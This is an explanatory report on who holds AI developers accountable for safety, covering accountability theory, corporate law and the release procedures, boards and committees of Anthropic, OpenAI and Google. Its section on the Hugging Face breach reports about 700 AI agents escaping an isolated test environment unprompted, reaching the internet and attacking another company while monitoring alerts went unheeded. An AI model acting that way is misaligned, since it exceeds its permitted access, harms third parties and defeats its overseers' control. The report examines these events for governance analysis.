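# Who is accountable for AI safety inside the companies that sell AI: responsibility, ethical review, use restrictions and how buyers can check them

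## What it means for an AI company to be accountable for safety

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to their models to hospitals, banks, governments and other firms. They mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to sell, and many have published rules for that decision. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models, lists twelve developers that had published such rules by December 2025. The rules typically describe tests, name the people who judge the results, and set out when the company would hold a model back. How far they bind anyone depends on ordinary features of company structure and law, most of which predate AI.

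A vendor is a company that develops a model or system and supplies it to others; some laws use the word "provider". A buyer is an organisation that purchases or licenses the system, and the legal term is often "deployer" once it starts using the system.

### Answering to somebody

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". People used it for openness, fairness, efficiency and good behaviour generally. Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough to let people check whether an institution was accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask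 questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagreed about that last element, and some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens held that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only handing over information. The consequences need only be possible, so a board that has never dismissed a chief executive can still hold one to account if it has the power to do so. Consequences can be formal, like a fine or a veto, or informal, as when bad publicity ends a career. Someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to act, but a parliament that has read the ombudsman's report can put pressure on the minister.

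Under this definition, a vendor is not accountable just because it publishes its test results. Publishing gives potential forums information they can use, but nobody has to read it and the vendor doesn't have to answer questions. Bovens had the European Union in mind, where officials face parliaments and courts they did not choose, whereas a company sets up many of its own forums. His definition allows for this, since an actor can choose to take on the obligation, as with a voluntary audit. A forum that the company created is most likely to fall short in its power to impose consequences.

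People often use the same word for three related ideas: responsibility for a task, moral blame and legal liability. Responsibility for a task comes with a job, so an engineer whose job is to run a test is responsible for running it even if nobody asks about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophers consider a person morally to blame only if that person had some causal part in the outcome, could have known what might happen, and was free to act otherwise. Legal liability concerns who must pay or be punished under the law, and people frequently confuse it with responsibility as a whole, according to the encyclopedia.

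In practice, causing a harm, having to explain it and having to pay for it don't always go together. A corporate officer may have to answer for a harm they did not cause, because of their position in the hierarchy or because they can explain what happened. A company can pay compensation without explaining anything. And if someone skips a safety test and, by luck, nobody gets hurt, there may be no damages to claim, but the board would still have good reason to demand an explanation.

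### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. In a company, a tester might report a result, a manager might pass on a summary, and an executive might rely on that summary, and each could truthfully say that someone else decided.

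Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in the 1990s and returned to it as a co-author of *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). No single person in a software firm makes all the decisions. Different groups write different parts of a program and take other parts from outside the firm, the finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware can also fail. Machine learning involves even more people. Some define the task and choose the data, others train many versions of a model and pick the best by a measure they choose, and others monitor it after release. A bias may enter with the data and grow during selection. Many builders also start from a model trained by another company, where many people had already worked on it.

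The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, is the classic example of how hard it can be to assign blame for harm caused by a computer system. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three of their deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Leveson and Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person because any single lapse might not have been fatal without the others.

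People can be responsible for a harm even if others would have caused it without them. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because everyone involved could use it and no one would be left responsible. Thompson therefore adjusts the usual test of causation, so that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Suppose two executives both approved a release that either could have approved alone. Each approval would have been necessary without the other, so both executives count as causes. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. In an oil spill, for example, particular people skipped particular precautions, even though no individual caused "the environmental harm." Ignorance doesn't excuse an executive who should have expected that kind of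 mistake, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish fast.

Even so, the individual faults may add up to far less than the disaster. Thompson proposes appointing people in advance whose whole job is to watch how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, where it is likely to fail. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame. These overseers need to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and well informed. It is hard to be both, because the best information tends to come from friends inside the organisation. The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which began with an explosion that killed eleven workers, shows what can happen without such overseers. Workers on the rig did not know at the time of the explosion who was in charge, and the government agency that regulated drilling was also responsible for promoting it.

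Bovens lists four ways for a forum to decide whom to hold to account. It can choose the organisation itself, the person at the top on behalf of everyone, every member for the whole, or each member for their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last is the fairest, but it is demanding because the forum has to find out who did what. A vendor that names one executive to approve releases makes the forum's job easier, provided that this executive really makes the decision.

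### Who answers to whom inside a company

A company's shareholders own it and elect a board of directors. The board appoints a chief executive to run the business day to day and can dismiss that person if it is dissatisfied. Many large American companies register in Delaware, so its corporate law matters far beyond the state. *The Delaware Way*, a page on the state's website, explains that the board manages the company or directs its management, and that directors owe "fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. Loyalty means putting the company ahead of oneself, and care means becoming properly informed before deciding. Courts generally defer to directors who do both.

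Directors' duties cover safety only indirectly, as the litigation over Boeing's 737 MAX showed. After two of the aircraft crashed, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed. She treated aircraft safety as "essential and mission critical" to the business, which meant the board had to oversee it rigorously, and she noted the allegation, reported by JD Supra, that no board committee was directly responsible for monitoring it. The ruling did not decide whether the directors were liable, and they later agreed to settle for $237.5 million. An AI vendor's board that has no system for hearing about dangerous models is probably taking a similar legal risk. But the board owes this duty to the company. The judge acknowledged, as Fortune (2021) reported, that the passengers and their families were the primary victims, but said corporate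 law recognises "another set of victims", Boeing and its stockholders, whose losses were the subject of the suit.

Some AI companies, including Anthropic, have become public benefit corporations, a legal form that appears to close this gap. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit it intends to produce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider outsiders' interests only to the extent that doing so also serves the stockholders.

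In July 2026, a court issued the first written ruling on directors' duties when control of a public benefit corporation changes hands. The case concerned MPower, a lender to international students that was short of cash and accepted a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must try to get the best price reasonably available, a rule known as Revlon after an earlier case. The court held that Revlon does not apply to public benefit corporations, because their directors must balance price against other interests, and it dismissed the suit. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that MPower won because the plaintiffs never alleged that its directors had failed to do this balancing, so the company did not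 have to prove that they had done it.

The public benefit corporation form allows directors to put safety ahead of money but does much less to make them do so. The statute protects any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. That test could protect a director who delays a profitable model as well as one who rushes its release. The company's stated public benefit does not give directors a duty to the affected public. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing, or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Directors must therefore consider the public, but the public is not a forum in Bovens's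 sense.

### From the developer to the person affected

A model often passes through several companies before it affects anyone. The developer trains it, and a cloud company may then resell access to it. A buyer, such as a hospital, builds it into a tool for sorting referrals. The patients whose referrals are sorted did not choose the tool and have probably never heard of the developer.

Each party in this chain has a contract with the next, and a contract generally binds only those who signed it. A hospital that bought through the reseller may have no agreement with the developer, and the patient has none with the developer or the reseller. Responsibility can be lost between any two parties. Developers design general models for many purposes while buyers use them for one, and Cooper and colleagues argue that a developer who describes the intended use too vaguely may share the blame when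 the model does not suit the buyer's purpose. Software companies have also long used their terms of service to disclaim responsibility.

The patient's position is even harder when the error is statistical. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time in testing. When it misses a tumour, the developer can say that some misses were always expected. That may be true, but if accuracy has fallen well below 94% since the hospital began using the tool, the same explanation can hide negligence. The patient cannot tell which is the case from a single result.

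### The two documents

Most of what vendors promise about severe risks is in their safety frameworks, the published rules each vendor uses to assess those risks and decide whether to develop or release a model. A framework usually starts with a feared outcome, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that outcome becomes a serious possibility, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen committed to publishing one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for stopping a release and eight gave conditions for stopping development. All twelve addressed accountability,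 but METR counted even stated intentions to set up oversight. Vendors write their own frameworks and can change them, even in places such as California, where the law now requires large developers to have one.

A usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, lets a vendor hold its customers accountable. It sets out what customers may and may not do with the vendor's systems, and customers normally accept it as part of the contract. Here the customer is the actor and the vendor is the forum, because the vendor can ask what a customer is doing, decide that it breaks the rules, and cut off access. The policy may not settle whether anyone can make the vendor enforce it or stop the vendor from granting an exception.

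### An unfinished test

Suppose a vendor called Larkfield has a safety framework that forbids releasing a model until the biology test is complete and the safety officer has signed off. A competitor announces a launch while Larkfield's test still needs nine more days. The early results look fine, the chief executive wants to release the model on Thursday, and the safety officer signs with a note that testing will continue. On Friday a cloud reseller adds the model to its catalogue, and a hospital group buys access the following week. The system card, which is published with the model to report its tests and known risks, describes the biology test as "ongoing".

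It can be unclear who decided to release an AI system, even when the safety officer formally approved it. The officer may say that the chief executive had already fixed the date, the chief executive may say that the officer signed, and the head of testing may say that the report was marked "incomplete" on its first page. All of them may be telling the truth. A useful answer names the person whose refusal would have stopped the release and includes some evidence that they could realistically have refused.

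*Who could have overruled them?* Larkfield's board could have, since the chief executive works for it. But a board that next meets in a month has no practical power over a decision made before then. Whether the board could really have intervened depends on whether the decision had to go to it before the release, and whether the directors knew enough about the test to object.

*Who was told?* The testers knew about the broken rule before the release. If the board learned of it afterwards, it could still demand an explanation but could no longer prevent the release. The hospital could have learned of it from the system card, but only if someone there read the word "ongoing" and understood that it meant a rule had been broken.

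Breaking the rule may have no consequences. The framework may name no penalty, and the board may be pleased with the sales. The hospital might have a claim if its contract required compliance with the framework, but that contract is with the reseller. Stockholders with a large enough stake could sue, although the directors would probably reply that they had made an informed decision. A patient could bring a claim only after being harmed, and would then have to show that nine more days of testing would have made a difference.

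## Who decides on a release: chief executives, safety officers and release committees

Anthropic's chief executive and a named safety officer decide together whether the company's models are safe enough to release. At OpenAI, an internal group advises the chief executive, who decides or picks someone else to decide. Google has published rules for this decision without naming the person or committee that makes it.

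### Anthropic: two people decide

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, took effect on 8 July. Its approval procedure centres on a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models and explain its decision to proceed.

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Directors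 can therefore read the internal criticism themselves instead of relying on a manager's summary.

The board and the trust therefore normally learn of a decision after two executives have made it. They have to approve the report themselves only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose much of it anyway. Suppose Anthropic concluded that models like its own made a biological attack much more likely, but that withholding its model would change little because a competitor sold a similar one. The two executives could not approve that release on their own. But the officer interprets the policy, so in a close case the officer could decide whether the argument played a major role, and therefore whether the officer's own decision goes to the board.

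The procedure also fits risk reports better than it fits individual releases, since many models come out between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company promises a separate analysis, but the five steps of the approval procedure apply to the periodic report. For an ordinary release, the main check is the officer's duty to approve it. The policy lists six duties for the officer:

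- proposing updates to the policy when it needs them;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or release models, based on the risk assessments;
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
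- making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

Thompson wanted organisations to appoint overseers whose whole job is to watch for failures. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes close to this role but also takes part in the decisions an overseer would watch. An employee who thinks a release broke the rules may not want to complain to the person who approved it. Anthropic therefore lets staff report, anonymously if they wish, to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and a board member receives complaints about the officer's own conduct. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, whether or not they prove true. A revised reporting policy that Anthropic (2026) published in March also lets employees ask informally about possible violations.

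In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. A chief executive would find it harder to push aside a co-founder than an ordinary employee, but a co-founder also has a great deal to gain from the company's success.

The approval procedure has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. It probably means that both must approve, which would let either of them block a release. The two must propose any changes to the policy together, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so anyone checking whether a release followed the rules must first find out which version applied on the release date.

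### OpenAI: a group advises and one person decides

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, then judges whether a model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing.

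Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report, and the group considers whether they reduce the risk enough. The group can ask for more evidence, or it can recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards.

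The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", or block a release by withholding advice. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, which it can renew, and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

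The group therefore cannot stop a release by refusing to support it. But OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so an executive who overruled a written warning would find a bad decision harder to defend later. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group also depends on the people who run the tests, and outsiders cannot easily tell how stable that work is. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

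OpenAI's leadership also decides on changes to the framework itself. The group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject, as it can with recommendations about models. Unlike Anthropic's executives, who need their board's approval to change their policy, OpenAI's leadership can change the framework without board approval, although the board could reverse the change.

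### What happened when a model reached the top threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

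Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety.

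The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will accept delay and expense for safety, but weaker evidence that the framework forced it to. The announcements were only eleven days apart, so the pause either began before the finding about Astra or was still under way when OpenAI described it. The company also cited a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as a reason for the pause. Some work on Astra met the new security requirements and could go ahead. In the August statement, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board, so an outsider cannot tell from it who ordered the pause or who could have refused.

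OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so. In August it promised to "evolve" the framework, and in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it was still working on a version to "codify these practices". No new version appeared among the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November, by which time Astra was on sale. OpenAI had set out its safeguards for Critical models in separate announcements, but the framework still instructed it to halt until it had specified them. Under the framework, the leadership that decided on the release also had the final say on whether the announcements satisfied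 that instruction.

### Google: a decision without a named decider

Google describes its tests in detail but says very little about who makes the decisions. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company assesses a new frontier model's dangerous abilities before its first release outside Google. If the model reaches a "Critical Capability Level", Google's main kind of capability threshold, staff must write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees. The same rule applies to some risky uses inside Google, such as automating AI research.

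In the three-sentence section on governance, Google writes that it has clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and that legal, compliance and safety reviews include ways to escalate a problem. The section names no person, role or committee, and does not mention Launch Review, Google DeepMind's internal forum for reviewing launches. An earlier version, from February 2025, gave three councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that would approve the company's response when a model neared a threshold.

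If a Google model caused harm, an outsider could not tell from the framework who should have stopped it, and would have to rely on Google to identify that person. A company can, however, have a strict committee and choose not to describe it.

### How the arrangements compare

Four other developers briefly described their arrangements in frameworks they published in 2025. At Microsoft, staff made a written recommendation, and the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision. At Amazon, if a model crossed a threshold, evaluators reported it to the head of the model team, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and senior leadership approved the safeguards before release. At Meta, staff from several disciplines reviewed the remaining risk before a leadership team decided on approval. xAI assigned "risk owners", each answerable for a particular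 danger.

The three fuller frameworks compare as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Internal experts, who draft the risk report | Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who could veto | Either of the two, if both must agree; board and trust when marginal risk plays a major role | Board, by reversing the decision | Nobody named apart from that function |
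| Who gets information | Board, trust and at least 200 employees, who see the full risk report | Board committee; employees who ask for a summary | Government authorities, in some serious cases |
| Who may change the rules | Board, after consulting the trust | Leadership, after the group's recommendation | Not named; "corporate governance bodies" review changes |

The companies differ in how they treat a competitor's release of an equally dangerous model. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on such a release goes to the board and the trust. OpenAI may relax its required safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions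 do not include a board vote. Google treats the availability of similar models as one factor among several, and reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models have few safeguards.

Anthropic's approach seems the most sensible of the three. Competitors often have similar models, so executives who want to launch can often make this argument, and it helps to have someone else judge it.

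### Which legal entity is responsible

The person who decides on a release may not work for the company legally responsible for it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Under section 6, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice for such models. Its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes.

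The section refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI decides on a release. Under that framework, the chief executive or a designated person decides. One executive could therefore approve a model for the whole world, and a separate company in Ireland would have to answer to European regulators for it. The section does not specify whether the Irish directors could keep a model out of Europe. Directors can normally stop their company from selling a product, but a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors.

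The two frameworks also cover different harms. The legal one includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that might kill 200 people would fall under the legal framework but below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. A buyer who asks whether OpenAI "followed its framework" should therefore specify which one, and which OpenAI company is making the promise.

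### GPT-4 in India and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute

Before the current framework, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the tests to the New York Times in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

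OpenAI's directors learned of the tests by chance. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in *The Optimist* (2025) that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned the missed review. Neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the president, had brought it up in the meeting.

A developer's release procedure does little good if a partner that already has the model can offer it to the public first. Anthropic's officer must review deployment partnerships, which could catch this problem when the companies sign the contract. The appendix on decision-making in OpenAI's current framework does not mention partners. Companies may also disagree about whether a limited test counts as a release. Google's governance function can waive the usual capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a small number of trusted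 testers. Ordinary search engine users would not count as trusted testers.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in 2023, was about whether it needed a review at all. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this.

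Whatever the explanation, Murati found the discrepancy only because she asked. A rule that requires review of some models is easy to avoid if the executive who wants to launch can also report, without anything in writing, that the rule does not apply. Under OpenAI's current framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered if that is unclear. Murati could have taken the question to that group, although leadership can still go ahead without it.

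### Should one executive decide?

The argument for letting one person decide is that decisions are faster and responsibility is clearer. A chief executive can weigh the test results, the safeguards and the consequences of delay together, and can act without waiting for a committee. If the decision turns out badly, the board knows whom to question. A committee can bring back the problem of many hands, since each member can say that the others were satisfied.

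Speed is a better reason for letting one person stop a model than for letting one person approve it. A dangerous training run may need to stop within minutes, whereas a release can usually wait a few days. OpenAI already separates the two decisions to some extent. Under the monitoring system it introduced in 2026, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. They do not have to persuade the chief executive first. Delaying a release does sometimes cause harm, for example when a new model would help defenders fix security flaws, but a faster review can reduce that harm without leaving out the reviewers.

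Clarity is a stronger argument, but it holds only if outsiders know who decided. OpenAI's chief executive can designate someone else to decide, so a buyer can't tell from the framework alone who approved a particular model. Publishing the approver's name with each system card would fix this and take almost no effort.

The main objection to letting the chief executive decide alone is that they also answer for revenue. If a competitor is about to launch, delay hurts the company immediately and visibly, while the harm that delay might prevent is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. Chief executives have reason to be careful, since a disaster could ruin the company. But they may underestimate the risk when they badly want to launch, and advisers they appointed may be slow to object. Handing the decision to a subordinate whose job depends on the chief executive does not remove this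 pressure.

Giving a safety officer sole authority would create the opposite problem, because that person might get the blame for every accident and little credit for a useful product. Requiring two approvals is a reasonable compromise, and Anthropic's procedure probably amounts to that. Two approvals work only if the officer can refuse without losing the job. Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to employees who report violations, but the governance section of its policy contains no similar promise to an officer who refuses to approve a release.

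## Boards, trusts and committees that can overrule the executives

A safety officer who refuses to approve a release needs someone above the chief executive to back the refusal. In an ordinary company, only the board of directors can do that. Some AI vendors have added a board committee or an outside trust, and the powers of these bodies vary widely.

An independent overseer needs four things. It must have the power to stop a release, because a body that can only advise has to persuade the people it is checking. It must have its own sources of information, or the executives will decide which problems it hears about. It needs staff, since most directors have other jobs and cannot work through the test results for every new model. Its members should not profit from the decision. This is hard to arrange in AI, because many of the people who understand the models well work for the companies that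 make them, invest in them or buy from them.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. At the time, a nonprofit controlled all of OpenAI, and its directors owed their duties to its mission, not to investors, so they were unusually free to act. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Most of the staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

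The directors had the power to dismiss Altman but little information. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to dismiss him, testified in 2026 in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. She said she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She came to believe that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him.

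Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty and candour, rather than to a single act. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another of the four, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. No dangerous model was at issue. WilmerHale, a law firm that later investigated for OpenAI, found that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown of trust and not by worries about product safety.

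The episode still matters for safety because dismissal is the power a board would have to use against a chief executive who insisted on a reckless release. The directors had full legal authority, but in practice they also needed the employees to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying money and computers, and both had a financial stake in the company. Piedmont Exedra reported that another director, Natasha McCauley, resigned after Altman's reinstatement. Toner also left. A narrower power, such as holding back one model for a month, should be easier to use because it gives staff and investors much less reason to revolt.

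### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, with roughly that narrower power. Altman was one of its first members but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

Much of the committee's present power comes from an agreement with the state of California. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. California's attorney general, who supervises charities that operate in the state, could have objected to the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions on which the office agreed not to object. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar conditions.

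Under Clause 8, the company's board may consider only the mission on matters of safety and security, and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance the two. Under this clause, a director could not properly defend a rushed release by pointing to a competitor's sales.

The clause still allows a director to argue for speed on other grounds. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity, and a director can sincerely believe that an earlier release brings those benefits sooner. The word "safely" would have made this harder to argue, but OpenAI removed it from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

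Clause 9 places the committee within the Foundation and requires a contract between the Foundation and the company to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Clause 11 confirms that the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee would be much weaker if it were bound by those thresholds, because the company writes them.

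Two clauses deal with independence. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's (clause 10), and at least one other director had to do the same within a year of the restructuring (clause 14).

OpenAI can end the memorandum only if both sides agree in writing. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and the Foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. This makes the committee's powers much firmer than a promise in a safety framework, which the vendor can revise. In Bovens's terms, the attorney general is a forum that OpenAI did not create and cannot dissolve.

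The committee's access to information is weaker. Clause 10 entitles its chair, Kolter, to attend the company's board meetings and to receive whatever the board regularly receives, plus anything else the board gets about safety. The clause doesn't help Kolter learn of a problem that executives keep from the board, and Toner's complaint was that executives had not told the board things.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, quotes it from the transcript. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and nobody had pushed back.

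Kolter was under oath, and even the coalition found his testimony encouraging. But he has an interest in showing that his committee works, and in the quoted testimony he does not identify the models, the reasons for the delays or their length. The absence of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything that would cost the company much money.

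### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment where staff were testing their hacking abilities and got into Hugging Face's systems. No one had told them to. About 700 agents (copies of the models using tools with little human direction) took part in the attack. The breach came nine months after the memorandum and is the most severe public test of OpenAI's oversight so far.

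OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the main source for who knew what. The 27 June decision appears in the company's longer technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
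| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents under test | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service until it failed | The security team opened an incident, fixed the faults it knew of, and evaluations resumed within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly announced an intrusion | OpenAI had not yet linked it to its own models |
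| 19–20 July | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests and notified Hugging Face |

OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control from its own alert of 19 July. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only after Hugging Face informed it. In both accounts, OpenAI's leaders understood what had happened only after the victim had detected the attack.

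The Safety and Security Committee appears in this record only after the breach was over. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing the review and that the company was regularly briefing it on new controls. The August account does not mention the committee. As Not For Private Gain points out, the public does not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. Either it had not, and so could not use its power to halt a model, or it had, and its members let the tests go on.

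In fairness to the committee, a handful of part-time directors cannot judge every security alert, and whoever was on call had to make the decision of 27 June quickly. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a review of upcoming releases would not have covered it. OpenAI also said that, "with the benefit of hindsight", the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

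But the committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release. Directors can decide in advance which events must be reported to them and which tests, once stopped, can restart only after someone independent agrees. Such a rule might have helped most with the July restart, because there was time to ask questions and another team already had the missing information. If someone had been required to collect every earlier report of agents escaping their limits before the restart, the May observations would probably have come up.

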